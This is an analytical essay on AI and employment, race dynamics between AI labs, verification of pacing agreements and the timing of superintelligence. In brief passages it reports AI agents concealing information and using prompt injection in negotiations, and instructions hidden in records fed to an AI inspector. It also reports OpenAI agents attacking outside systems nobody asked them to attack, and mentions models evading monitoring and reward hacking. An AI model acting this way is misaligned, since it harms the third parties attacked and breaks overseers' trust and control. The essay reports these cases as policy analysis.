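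Suppose a trade employs 100 people and AI takes over 40% of their tasks, so that 60 people can now produce what 100 did. What happens next depends on how far prices fall and on the price elasticity of demand, ε, which measures how strongly sales respond to price. If the price falls by 30% and the elasticity is constant, the number of workers is:

Workers = 100 × 0.6 × 0.7^(−ε)

The table also shows what happens if the price falls by less.

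| Fall in price | Elasticity | Rise in sales | Workers afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.5 | 71% | 102 |
| 30% | 0.5 | 20% | 72 |
| 10% | 1.5 | 17% | 70 |
| None | Any | None | 60 |

If the price falls by 30%, the trade keeps all its workers only when the elasticity of demand is at least about 1.4. Demand may be that elastic for custom software, which people would buy much more of if it were cheaper. This is less likely for funerals or tax returns, since most people need only a fixed number of them.

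Customers' spending on the product also affects jobs in other industries. When the elasticity is 0.5, customers spend about 16% less on the product in total, and the money they save can create jobs elsewhere. When it is 1.5, they spend about 20% more on the product and have less to spend on other things, so some of the 102 jobs may replace jobs in other industries.

The table also shows how much Andreessen's argument depends on competition. If a single company controls the trade and doesn't lower its price, 40 people lose their jobs and the owners keep the savings. The owners will spend or invest some of that money, but the jobs it creates may be in another country or need different skills.

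### When AI can also do the new tasks

In the second row of the table, 28 people need new work. If people do all the new tasks, 28 jobs' worth is enough to employ them. If AI can do 40% of the new tasks, it takes about 47 jobs' worth, and if AI can do 90%, it takes 280. Andreessen considered this possibility in 2023 and argued that the cycle would repeat, with rising wages and ever more abundance. But higher demand creates jobs only if there are tasks left for people to do. If AI could do everything more cheaply than people, companies could double their output without hiring anyone.

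Earlier machines were specialised, so they left plenty of tasks for people. A tractor could replace a farm worker, but it could not learn the factory job the worker took next. A general-purpose AI model may be able to learn the new job too, so it matters how widely such models can already replace people.

The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is one of the better measures. It uses 240 projects that freelancers had completed, including animations, building designs and data analysis. Half of the projects had taken a person more than 11.5 hours. An AI agent gets the client's instructions and files, and human evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's. The agent's automation rate is the share of projects on which its work is at least as good as the freelancer's and a reasonable client would accept it.

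In October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported that the model scored 41.3%. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, had scored 17.9%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 20.8%.

The 41.3% score can't be read as the share of jobs AI can do, because Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work, projects that required talking to the client, and work whose results take time to judge. The index also gives a $50 logo the same weight as a $5,000 design. And if an agent succeeds on two projects in five, someone still has to check which ones succeeded, which for some projects may take as long as doing the work. Even so, a rise this large in 13 months, across so many kinds of work, weakens the assumption that new tasks will remain human work for long. Retraining for a new occupation is wasted if it takes two years and AI learns the occupation in one.

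Andreessen's defenders can answer that people could find work even if AI were better at everything, because of what economists call comparative advantage. A surgeon who types faster than any receptionist still hires one, because an hour of surgery is worth more than an hour of typing. Similarly, if there isn't enough computing power for every task, its owners will use it for the most valuable ones and leave others to people.

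The argument is sound, but it shows only that people will have work, not that the work will pay a decent wage. If AI can do an hour's worth of someone's work for $3, employers have little reason to pay a person more than that for the same result. As computing gets cheaper, that limit falls. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960, although demand for transport had grown enormously. Horses could still do some work, but it was seldom worth the cost of keeping them.

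People have advantages that horses lacked. They can own shares and vote, and other people often prefer them to machines as nurses, teachers and musicians. That preference will preserve some jobs, but how many is uncertain and depends partly on whether customers still have the income to pay for human work.

Ajeya Cotra, an AI safety researcher, told 80,000 Hours about a panel that had not thought through AI's effect on jobs. The moderator asked about ten technologists, investors and safety specialists whether AI would probably be able to do everything humans can do by 2030. Seven or eight raised their hands. Later, eight said that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the next ten years. Cotra did not raise her hand either time. If the group numbered ten, at least five people must have held both views.

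The two views can be consistent, for example if AI stays expensive or people strongly prefer human service. But when Cotra asked about the tension, panellists instead backed away from the first prediction, saying that such AI already existed in a sense. That makes the second prediction easier to believe, but we can no longer learn much from it about what would happen to jobs if AI really could do everything.

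The disagreement may therefore be mostly about timing. According to a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace analysis described in Fortune (2026), the "alarmed" and the "excited" disagree about how fast AI will improve, how fast companies will adopt it, and whether new jobs will appear soon enough.

### The labour market in late 2026

So far, AI has not caused mass unemployment in the United States. The unemployment rate was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier, and in October there were 1.09 job openings for every unemployed person, according to The Straits Times' *US economy unexpectedly shed jobs in November; unemployment rate falls to 4%* (2026).

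The low unemployment rate is partly due to a smaller workforce. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, and IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%* (2026) reports that the labour force had shrunk by about a million people in a year. Someone who gives up looking for work no longer counts as unemployed, so AI could in principle reduce employment without raising the unemployment rate. But that explanation doesn't fit well with the fall of 547,000 in November in the number of people outside the labour force who wanted a job. Economists point instead to retirements and tighter immigration.

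Goldman Sachs, the investment bank, counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026). The bank also estimates that construction linked to data centres employs 319,000 more people than it would if it had followed the industry's general trend since 2022.

Subtracting one figure from the other doesn't show that AI has created 111,000 jobs, because the first counts announcements, the second is an estimate, and they cover different periods. Layoff figures also leave out jobs that companies stop filling, and many construction jobs end when the building is finished. A laid-off graphic designer is also unlikely to become an electrician quickly.

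Companies' explanations for layoffs are unreliable too. A company may blame AI because it sounds better than weak sales, or leave AI out to avoid bad publicity. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which tracks announced job cuts, counted 1,265 attributed to AI in October and 20,992 in November, though AI itself changed far less than that in a month.

A survey by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, covered more than 8,000 employers in 13 countries, according to Infobae's *Goldman Sachs contó 208.000 despidos en Estados Unidos* (2026). Among companies that used AI, 39% had added staff in the past year and 11% had cut staff, compared with 12% of companies that did not use AI. Of the AI users that cut staff, only 9% said AI had played a major part.

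This suggests that AI has had a small effect inside the companies that adopt it, but not that AI made them grow. Successful companies may be quicker to buy new software and might have hired more people anyway. The survey could also miss harm to competitors. If one translation agency uses AI to take customers from another, the first may hire people while the second closes before it can be surveyed.

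Employment has weakened much more in some occupations. Goldman estimates that American call centres employ 39% fewer people than their earlier trend would predict, according to Infobae. Much of that gap may have nothing to do with AI, because companies have been moving call-centre work abroad for decades.

Even people who find new jobs may end up worse off. According to IBTimes UK's *'AI Labor Disruption'* (2026), Goldman found that workers displaced by past automation often had a harder time changing jobs, and lost more earnings, than other people who lost work.

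Young people seem to have the most trouble. In the OECD survey, 47% of employers that gave AI any role in their staff cuts said it had hurt inexperienced workers more, and 9% said the opposite. One exception is Bartesian, a Chicago company that makes cocktail machines. Its chief executive told the Associated Press that AI now does routine work that used to occupy senior staff, so the company hires more junior people to manage the tools, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026).

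None of these figures isolates AI's effect on jobs, because nobody can observe the same economy without AI. Goldman has estimated that effect from each industry's exposure to AI. IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Warns AI Is Cutting Jobs Beyond Silicon Valley* (2026) reports that AI reduces American job growth by about 25,000 a month by replacing some workers and adds about 9,000 by helping others. The net loss of 16,000 jobs a month is roughly 190,000 a year in a labour force of 170 million, which is small enough for an unrelated change in interest rates or immigration to hide.

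### How quickly the jobs disappear

Goldman expects a larger effect over time. In October it forecast that AI would displace about 9% of American workers, or about 15 million people, over a decade, according to IBTimes UK. The country's ability to absorb these losses depends on how evenly they are spread.

If 15 million people lose their jobs over ten years, at a rate of 1.5 million a year, and each needs six months to find another, about 750,000 of them are out of work at any time, which adds about 0.4 percentage points to the unemployment rate. If the same 15 million lose their jobs within two years, nearly 4 million are out of work at once, which adds about 2.2 points. The search would also take longer, because so many people would be applying for the same jobs.

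Job losses from AI are quite likely to be uneven. Goldman found that companies have historically delayed layoffs from automation until downturns, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*. The low unemployment of 2026 may therefore reflect a healthy economy in which companies have not yet acted on what AI lets them do, and it does not prove that they never will.

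### Training and job matching

AI can help people move to new work. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer-support workers who received an AI assistant at different times. It suggested replies based on what the best workers did. Workers with the assistant resolved about 15% more problems an hour, and the least experienced gained most. Workers kept some of the improvement during software outages, so they had probably learned from the assistant.

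That training was impressive, but it taught people to do better in jobs they already had. The same kind of AI now answers many customers on its own. Retraining a call-centre worker as a nurse would also require supervised practice with patients and months without a full wage.

AI can also speed up hiring. In a 2025 experiment, Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs in the Philippines to an interview with either a person or an AI. Human recruiters made all the final decisions. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer and 17% more likely to still be in the job after a month.

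Better matching does not necessarily create jobs, however. Bruno Crépon and colleagues tested this in a 2013 study of help for unemployed graduates in France. Those who got the help found stable jobs sooner, but the gains soon faded and came partly from taking jobs that other job seekers would have got, especially where jobs were scarce. An AI adviser could have the same effect if it helped everyone apply for the same few vacancies. It would be more useful when vacancies outnumber unemployed people, as in late 2026, than in the recession that Goldman worries about.

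Developers also influence how many people will need this help. Daron Acemoglu, who wrote the 2019 paper with Pascual Restrepo, expects AI to cause a net loss of less than 2–4% of jobs over five years. According to IBTimes UK, he argues that job losses depend on what companies choose to build, and that companies invest too much in replacing workers and too little in tools that make workers more useful. AI could help design such tools, but a company will build them only if they are more profitable than replacing workers or if the law gives it a reason to.

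### Who receives the gains

Suppose AI doubles an economy's output but halves total wages. There would be enough for everyone to live better, but someone who had only a wage would be poorer unless prices fell by at least half. Andreessen argues that the owners of a technology earn most by selling it to everybody, so everybody gets it. That is a good reason to expect AI services to be cheap. But a translator who can use the AI that replaced her for $20 a month still has to pay rent, which may not fall, because AI does not create more land in the middle of a city.

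a16z, as Andreessen's firm calls itself, has another answer, based on an idea from the economist William Baumol. When productivity rises in one industry, employers elsewhere have to raise wages to keep their staff. A barber today cuts hair about as fast as a barber did a century ago but earns far more, because otherwise he would do something else. Growth in AI could raise the pay of electricians and carers in the same way.

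This works only while the growing industries need more people. If AI companies can expand without hiring many workers, they put little pressure on other employers to raise pay. Displaced office workers may even push wages down by looking for work as carers. Data-centre construction currently pushes wages up by competing for skilled workers, but IBTimes UK reports that Goldman expects the boost to growth from AI investment to peak in late 2026 or early 2027.

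Governments can share the gains in other ways. Since 1982, Alaska has paid its residents an annual dividend from a fund built on oil revenue, and a country could do something similar with taxes on AI companies or shares in them. It could also subsidise low wages or pay people while they retrain. Many governments raise much of their revenue by taxing wages, so if AI removes jobs, they may need a new source of money just when more people need support. A government might hesitate to tax AI companies heavily if it feared falling behind a rival country.

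AI can estimate what each of these policies would cost and who would gain, but it cannot settle how much the owners of AI owe the people it replaces, because people disagree about fairness and power as well as facts. Better forecasts might make a compromise easier to reach, but legislators would still have to vote for it, and the people who would pay have a reason to oppose it and the money to do so.

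## Can AI help rivals out of an arms race?

A government that fears falling behind a rival has a reason not to slow its AI companies, even for safety. Companies are in the same position with each other. Each may believe that everyone is moving too fast and still see no advantage in slowing down alone.

### Why both sides race

Suppose two companies, A and B, each choose between racing and pacing. Pacing means building AI slowly enough for safety work to keep up. The table shows a score for each outcome, and higher scores are better.

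| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B paces, A gets 3 by pacing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by pacing and 2 by racing. Racing is one point better in both cases, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 2. They would each get 3 if both paced, but promises don't help, because a company that believes its rival's promise does best by breaking its own. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

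Not everyone accepts these numbers. Andreessen expects fast development to do far more good than harm, so on his view both companies may do better if they both race than if they both pace, and then there is no dilemma. Someone very worried about losing control of AI might score racing alone at 2.5, since a disaster would hurt the winner too. A would then prefer to pace if B did, and would race only for fear that B was racing. In that case, the companies would need reassurance that the other is pacing more than they would need punishment for racing.

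AI could help move rivals from the first situation to the second by producing evidence of danger that both sides believe. Carlsmith suggests that AI-assisted forecasts and risk assessments could make developers more cautious even without an agreement.

### More rivals and more information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between any number of teams. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest value of c − s wins, so a team can make up for lower capability by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

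The model also includes enmity, e, which measures how much each team minds losing. At e = 0, a team doesn't care who wins. At e = 1, it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. The teams settle at a Nash equilibrium, where none can do better by changing its own level of safety alone. If n teams compete and none knows anyone's capability, including its own, the risk of disaster is:

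Risk = 1 − µ / (e × n)

The risk rises with the number of teams (n) and the enmity between them (e), and falls as skill matters more relative to cutting corners (µ). It is zero if µ is at least e × n.

When every team knows every other team's capability, the leader takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. A leader that is barely ahead takes almost none, because otherwise the runner-up could overtake it by being a little more reckless. With µ = 1, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

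| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows anyone's capability | Everyone knows everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

Adding teams does not always increase the danger. If each team knows only its own capability and µ is high, only weak teams cut corners on safety, and they seldom win against many others.

The result about information complicates the hope that AI will calm a race by making rivals more transparent. An inspection could support an agreement by confirming a rival's precautions, but it could also reveal that the rival is only two weeks behind, which could make the leader drop its own precautions. However, the model leaves out agreements, and Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy makes trust harder to build. They suggest reducing enmity through joint projects and shared discoveries.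 The model also assumes a single race that ends when the first team finishes, whereas AI companies overtake each other every few months.

### Finding a deal

Carlsmith lists several ways AI could help rivals coordinate. It could act as a negotiator, find deals that benefit both sides, and design commitments that others can check.

Suppose company A would accept a wait of up to eight weeks before using a new model for research, and company B insists on at least six. Neither wants to reveal its limit, because the other would then push for exactly that. Each could tell an AI mediator its limit in confidence, and the mediator could propose seven weeks. A human mediator could do this too, but an AI could compare thousands of possible deals that combine waiting periods, inspections and exemptions. But both sides would have to trust whoever ran the AI, and the Chinese government, for example, is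 unlikely to confide its limits to a model on an American company's servers.

The best-known experiment on AI mediation involved ordinary people who disagreed about politics. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, published a study in *Science* of the "Habermas Machine", a language-model system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. In total, 5,734 people in Britain took part. Members of small groups each wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The system drafted many group statements, predicted how each member would rank them, and put forward those with the most predicted support. Members then criticised the winning statement, and the system revised it.

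Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of a human mediator 56% of the time. This is a modest advantage, and the mediators were other participants, not professionals. Groups were also less divided after the process than before.

The task was also easier than arms control because the participants had little reason to lie about their opinions and didn't have to do anything after agreeing. Rivals in an arms race may exaggerate their demands, and they would have to give something up under an agreement. A 2025 study led by Michelle Vaccaro at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology is closer to that situation. In it, AI agents conducted well over 100,000 negotiations with each other, using instructions that people had written. Warmer agents tended to get better results, but some agents concealed information or used prompt injection on the other side. A government that sent an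 AI to negotiate would therefore have to protect it from the other government's AI.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) recommends building and testing AI tools for deal-making now, partly because some agreements are possible only early. Before anyone knows who will win, each side can gain from a promise to share power afterwards, but a clear winner has much less reason to make one.

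AI also can't speed up the people who must approve a deal as much as it speeds up technology. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines the past century happening ten times faster, so that the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days. An AI could draft a treaty in minutes, but leaders would still need time to understand it, consult their allies and decide whether to trust the other side.

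### Checking that both sides keep it

An agreement changes the choice between pacing and racing only if breaking it carries a penalty. Suppose a company that races while its rival paces loses 2 points if caught. If p is the chance of detection, its expected score is 4 − 2p. At p = 50%, this equals the 3 points it would get by pacing, so it gains nothing by cheating.

Suppose AI becomes so powerful that racing alone is worth 10 instead of 4. The expected score is then 10 − 2p, which never falls below 8.

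| Prize for racing alone | Chance of detection | Expected score for racing | Score for pacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 3.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 50% | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 90% | 2.2 | 3 |
| 10 | 50% | 9 | 3 |
| 10 | 100% | 8 | 3 |

With the larger prize, no detection rate is enough. Growing capability can therefore make an agreement easier to check but also more tempting to break. Rivals will keep to the agreement only if the penalty for cheating, multiplied by the chance of detection, is at least as large as the gain from cheating. With a prize of 10 and a detection rate of 50%, the penalty would have to be 14. A government might struggle to impose that penalty on a company or another country that had just built the most powerful AI in the world.

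Early detection can deter racing more than a larger fine can. If an inspector catches the racer before it finishes, its rival has time to race too. The racer then gets 2 instead of 10, and the penalty reduces this to zero. If the chance of detection is p, the racer's expected score is 10 × (1 − p), which falls to 3 when p reaches 70%. A monitor that detects a breach during training is therefore worth much more than an investigation that proves one a year later.

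A 2025 report by Mauricio Baker and colleagues describes six ways for countries to check each other's large-scale AI work. One uses security features built into AI chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. The report finds the approach promising, but says that many of the devices have not yet been built or thoroughly tested.

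AI could help design these devices and could itself serve as an inspector. Carlsmith mentions trustworthy inspection that preserves privacy. An AI inspector could read a company's training records inside the company's own building and report only whether the company had broken the rules. Both sides could then delete the AI, so it wouldn't retain trade secrets as a human inspector would. But the company could give the AI false records or hide instructions to it in real ones, and both sides would first need to be confident that the inspector didn't favour the other. Checking an AI's safety work raises the same problems, but here a rival has a motive to exploit them.

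Inspection and secrecy already conflict in practice. Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, examine internal data and interview its staff. METR estimated that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the company's many redactions made METR's work harder for others to check. He said that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help others go faster.

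### The call for a way to slow down

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading American AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, reported that it had 1,224 signatures, along with endorsements from OpenAI and Anthropic. The signatories describe the problem shown in the race table, where each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They say the world lacks the tools to pace AI development deliberately, and they ask the US government to support an international effort to create those tools.

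The letter, which had more than 1,300 signatures according to Fist and Khan's *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Fist and Khan argue that this preparation is worthwhile despite great uncertainty about the risk, provided governments choose measures that would have few downsides if the danger turned out to be exaggerated.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive went further. Dario Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), argued that companies had to slow the improvement of their models because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors. Amodei was also alarmed by an incident in which a group of OpenAI's agents attacked outside systems that nobody had asked them to attack. His plan has three steps:

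1. Each leading company lets outside evaluators work inside it with the same sort of access as employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

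Amodei considers the first step essential for verifying any promise to pace, and compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its competitors, and OpenAI followed. But the evaluators don't seem to have received all the access that was offered. Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not given them full employee-like access, because they have intellectual property to protect. For now the inspectors are people, but an AI inspector that could keep secrets would be useful here.

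### Anthropic's delayed training run

On November 30, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed putting similar ideas into American law. Anthropic also announced a delay in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Pretraining of its next model would move from November to January at the earliest, so that the company could first improve security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had already moved from improving capabilities to safety, security and related work, and that more than 100 other employees were following.

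In the race table, a company that slows down alone gets the worst score. Anthropic may have been willing to slow down alone because a six-week delay is shorter than its lead. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports Amodei's view that the delay is substantial, since American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Anthropic's share price rose by 15.9% that day. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that index funds had to buy the stock then, so the rise doesn't prove that investors liked the delay. Still, investors evidently did not see it as a serious loss.

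Amodei also thinks caution can bring commercial advantages, through what he calls a "race to the top". Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and Amodei says those companies then become much more interested in the same practices. If he is right, competition for staff increases the reward for pacing without any treaty or inspector. The effect probably weakens as the prize for winning grows, and it has little influence on foreign governments.

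The delay is also hard to verify. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and that the company decides when its safety work is good enough to continue. The strongest outside evidence is Anthropic's October filing to sell shares, which had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. A false statement there could bring legal trouble, so Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic did postpone something.

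Even a real delay may change little. Anthropic is continuing smaller experiments, which according to UA.News will make up for part of the lost time, and its competitors have not promised to wait.

Anthropic has also promised to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on more capable ones. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before any company uses a much stronger model to develop its successor. A law would help with the dilemma because it would also apply to competitors, provided that evaluators could tell capabilities research from safety research. Tech Trenches notes that under the 14-day rule, Anthropic decides which research is which. People would have to write and enforce the law, though AI could help evaluators search a company's records for experiments that broke it.

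### Where to set a limit

OpenAI had been slowing down too. *People must remain in control of the future*, which its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published on the same day as Amodei's essay, says that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, and that this hurt its competitive position. Altman and Brockman complain that they must make such decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. They propose limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and want companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each one.

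OpenAI's suggested measure is perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text. A model that always gave the correct next word a 50% chance would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely words. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the logarithm of perplexity for the company's models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on text they had not seen in training. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that this logarithm fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4, and that OpenAI saw transformative abilities in mathematics and hacking appear below 0.8.

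Publishing these figures was a concession, since they show rivals how far OpenAI has got. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the figure fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. A fall of 0.1 would take four and a half years at the old rate and less than eight months at the new one. The figures could support a common limit, but until there is one, they mainly give competitors information about capability, which raises the risk in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

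Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's curve and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that perplexity has serious drawbacks as a limit. Perplexity describes a model after pretraining, and reinforcement learning can then make the model much more capable. The Chinese technology site IT之家 gives his figures for four OpenAI models in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, with capability scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

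| Model | Logarithm of perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan also warns that companies could game the measure, for example by relying more on reinforcement learning, which can teach models to cheat if the rewards are badly designed. He would combine several checks, including capability tests after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and auditors inside companies.

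AI could help with these checks, since companies already use it to design and run tests of new models. But OpenAI's proposal leaves more basic questions open. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that it does not specify where the first limit should be, who would verify that companies respected it, or what would happen to a company that exceeded it. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) adds that Pachocki did not specify what safety milestone would let companies go past a limit. Without a verifier or a penalty, rivals who sign up would face almost the same choice as before.

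### Governments and the suspicion of self-interest

David Sacks, an investor and adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. Regulatory capture is when an industry shapes the rules meant to control it so that they serve its own interests. Sacks had made the same accusation against Anthropic a year earlier. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) thought Anthropic's leaders believed what they said about the danger.

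Sincerity does not fully answer the charge, because a company can sincerely support a rule that also hurts its competitors. The effect depends on the rule. Compulsory audits and reports could favour large companies, which can afford them more easily. A fixed limit on capability would bind the leader first and let the others catch up, so it would be a poor way to protect a lead. AI could estimate how much each rule would hurt each company, but someone who suspects Anthropic's motives is unlikely to accept Claude's figures.

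China raised a similar suspicion. Alberto Romero, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, writes that Xi Jinping called Amodei's September proposal a "Cold War playbook", and that the state newspaper *Global Times* saw it as an attempt to hold China back and preserve American dominance. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had supported the proposal. Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". That view corresponds to a prize close to 10 in the table, and better inspection alone will not satisfy a leader who holds it.

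The AI Futures Project, a research group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has published a more ambitious plan called *AI 2040: Plan A*. It would have the United States and China pause frontier AI research for a couple of years, with elaborate measures to prevent cheating. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compares the plan to a fairy tale, because it needs world leaders to put aside politics, personal interest and greed.

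Governments have taken smaller steps. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, an agreement with American AI companies, encourages them to let evaluators in. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz quotes Altman's view that perplexity could help the companies keep their promise in the accord to develop common safety standards. In September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Either government could use it to warn the other about an AI system that had escaped control, but not to check whether the other had slowed down.

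## Will the help arrive before the danger?

Anthropic delayed its next training run so that safety work could catch up. A delay like this helps only if people use the time well, and it does harm if better AI could be curing diseases or preventing wars in the meantime. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) points out that researchers have put much more effort into predicting when very advanced AI will arrive than into working out which date would be best.

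### Risks that build up and risks of a single step

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom argued that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, could reduce other dangers as well as create its own. The order in which technologies arrive therefore matters. Suppose nanotechnology and superintelligence each carry a 10% risk of catastrophe. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity faces both risks, for a total of 19% (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). If superintelligence comes first and, when it goes well, makes nanotechnology safe, the total is 10%.

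Bostrom also distinguished state risks from step risks, as EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* explains. A state risk comes from staying in a situation, such as living on a planet that an asteroid could hit. It grows with time, so a risk of 0.1% a year adds up to about 9.5% over a century. A step risk comes from moving into a new situation, such as launching the first superintelligence, and doesn't generally depend on how long the move takes.

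If superintelligence would end the state risks, those risks are a reason to build it quickly. The step risk is a reason to prepare, but waiting reduces it only if somebody does useful safety work in the meantime.

A simple model can balance the two. Let h be the state risk per year, R the risk of launching superintelligence now, and k the share of R that a year of safety work removes. Waiting a little longer reduces the launch risk at a rate of k × R. It also adds state risk at a rate of h × (1 − R), because a disaster during the wait makes a difference only if the launch would have gone well. The best time to launch is when the two are equal, which gives:

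R = h / (h + k)

The table assumes that launching now carries a 10% risk and that safety work removes 5% of the remaining risk each year.

| State risk per year | Launch when the AI risk reaches | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.0% | 33 years |
| 0.5% | 9.1% | 2 years |
| 1% | 16.7% | None |

These numbers are invented, but they show how much depends on the state risk, which nobody knows well. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* found that accepting a few percent of AI risk could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more. Better safety methods could therefore backfire by leading someone to launch an AGI they would otherwise have been too frightened to launch.

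*Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* (Betz, 2017) sets out, step by step, another argument from Bostrom's book for starting early. The argument is that society will prepare seriously only once a large effort to build superintelligence is under way. If that effort starts while the supporting technology is still poor, it will take longer to succeed, which leaves more time to prepare. This supports starting early, but not going as fast as possible afterwards. The large effort has now begun, so the argument has little bearing on what companies should do next.

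### The cost of delay to people alive today

Ageing and disease can also count as a state risk. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes that about 170,000 people die every day and argues that superintelligence might prevent most of these deaths. He compares launching it to operating on a patient with severe heart disease, who could die in surgery but will certainly die without it.

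Bostrom considers only the interests of people who already exist. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the promise of very long lives. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

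This calculation compares launching immediately with never launching. When waiting can make AI safer, Bostrom often finds that a delay is best, usually of less than ten years. A remaining life expectancy of 40 years corresponds to a state risk of about 2.5% a year. With k still at 5%, the formula above then gives a launch when the AI risk reaches about 33%, compared with 2% for a state risk of 0.1%, which might represent the danger of human extinction from other causes. People who agree on all the technical facts could therefore disagree widely about when to launch, because some count individual deaths and others count only human extinction.

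Bostrom recommends being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the capability quickly and then pausing before using it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the actual system, with very rapid progress in the first weeks or months, productive work for the next year or so, and slower gains after that. In many of his scenarios, the best pause lasts between a few months and a few years. He warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good, and that safety tests are valuable only if decision-makers will act on the results.

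The strongest objection is that the model leaves out important considerations. Existing people care about their children and whether humanity continues, not only about living longer themselves. The model also gives no weight to future generations, and counting them could justify very long delays, as Bostrom himself showed in 2003. A foreword to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* says that choosing the best date overall would require considering other important factors. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58 and would like to reach 65, reads the paper as an argument for AI accelerationism, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

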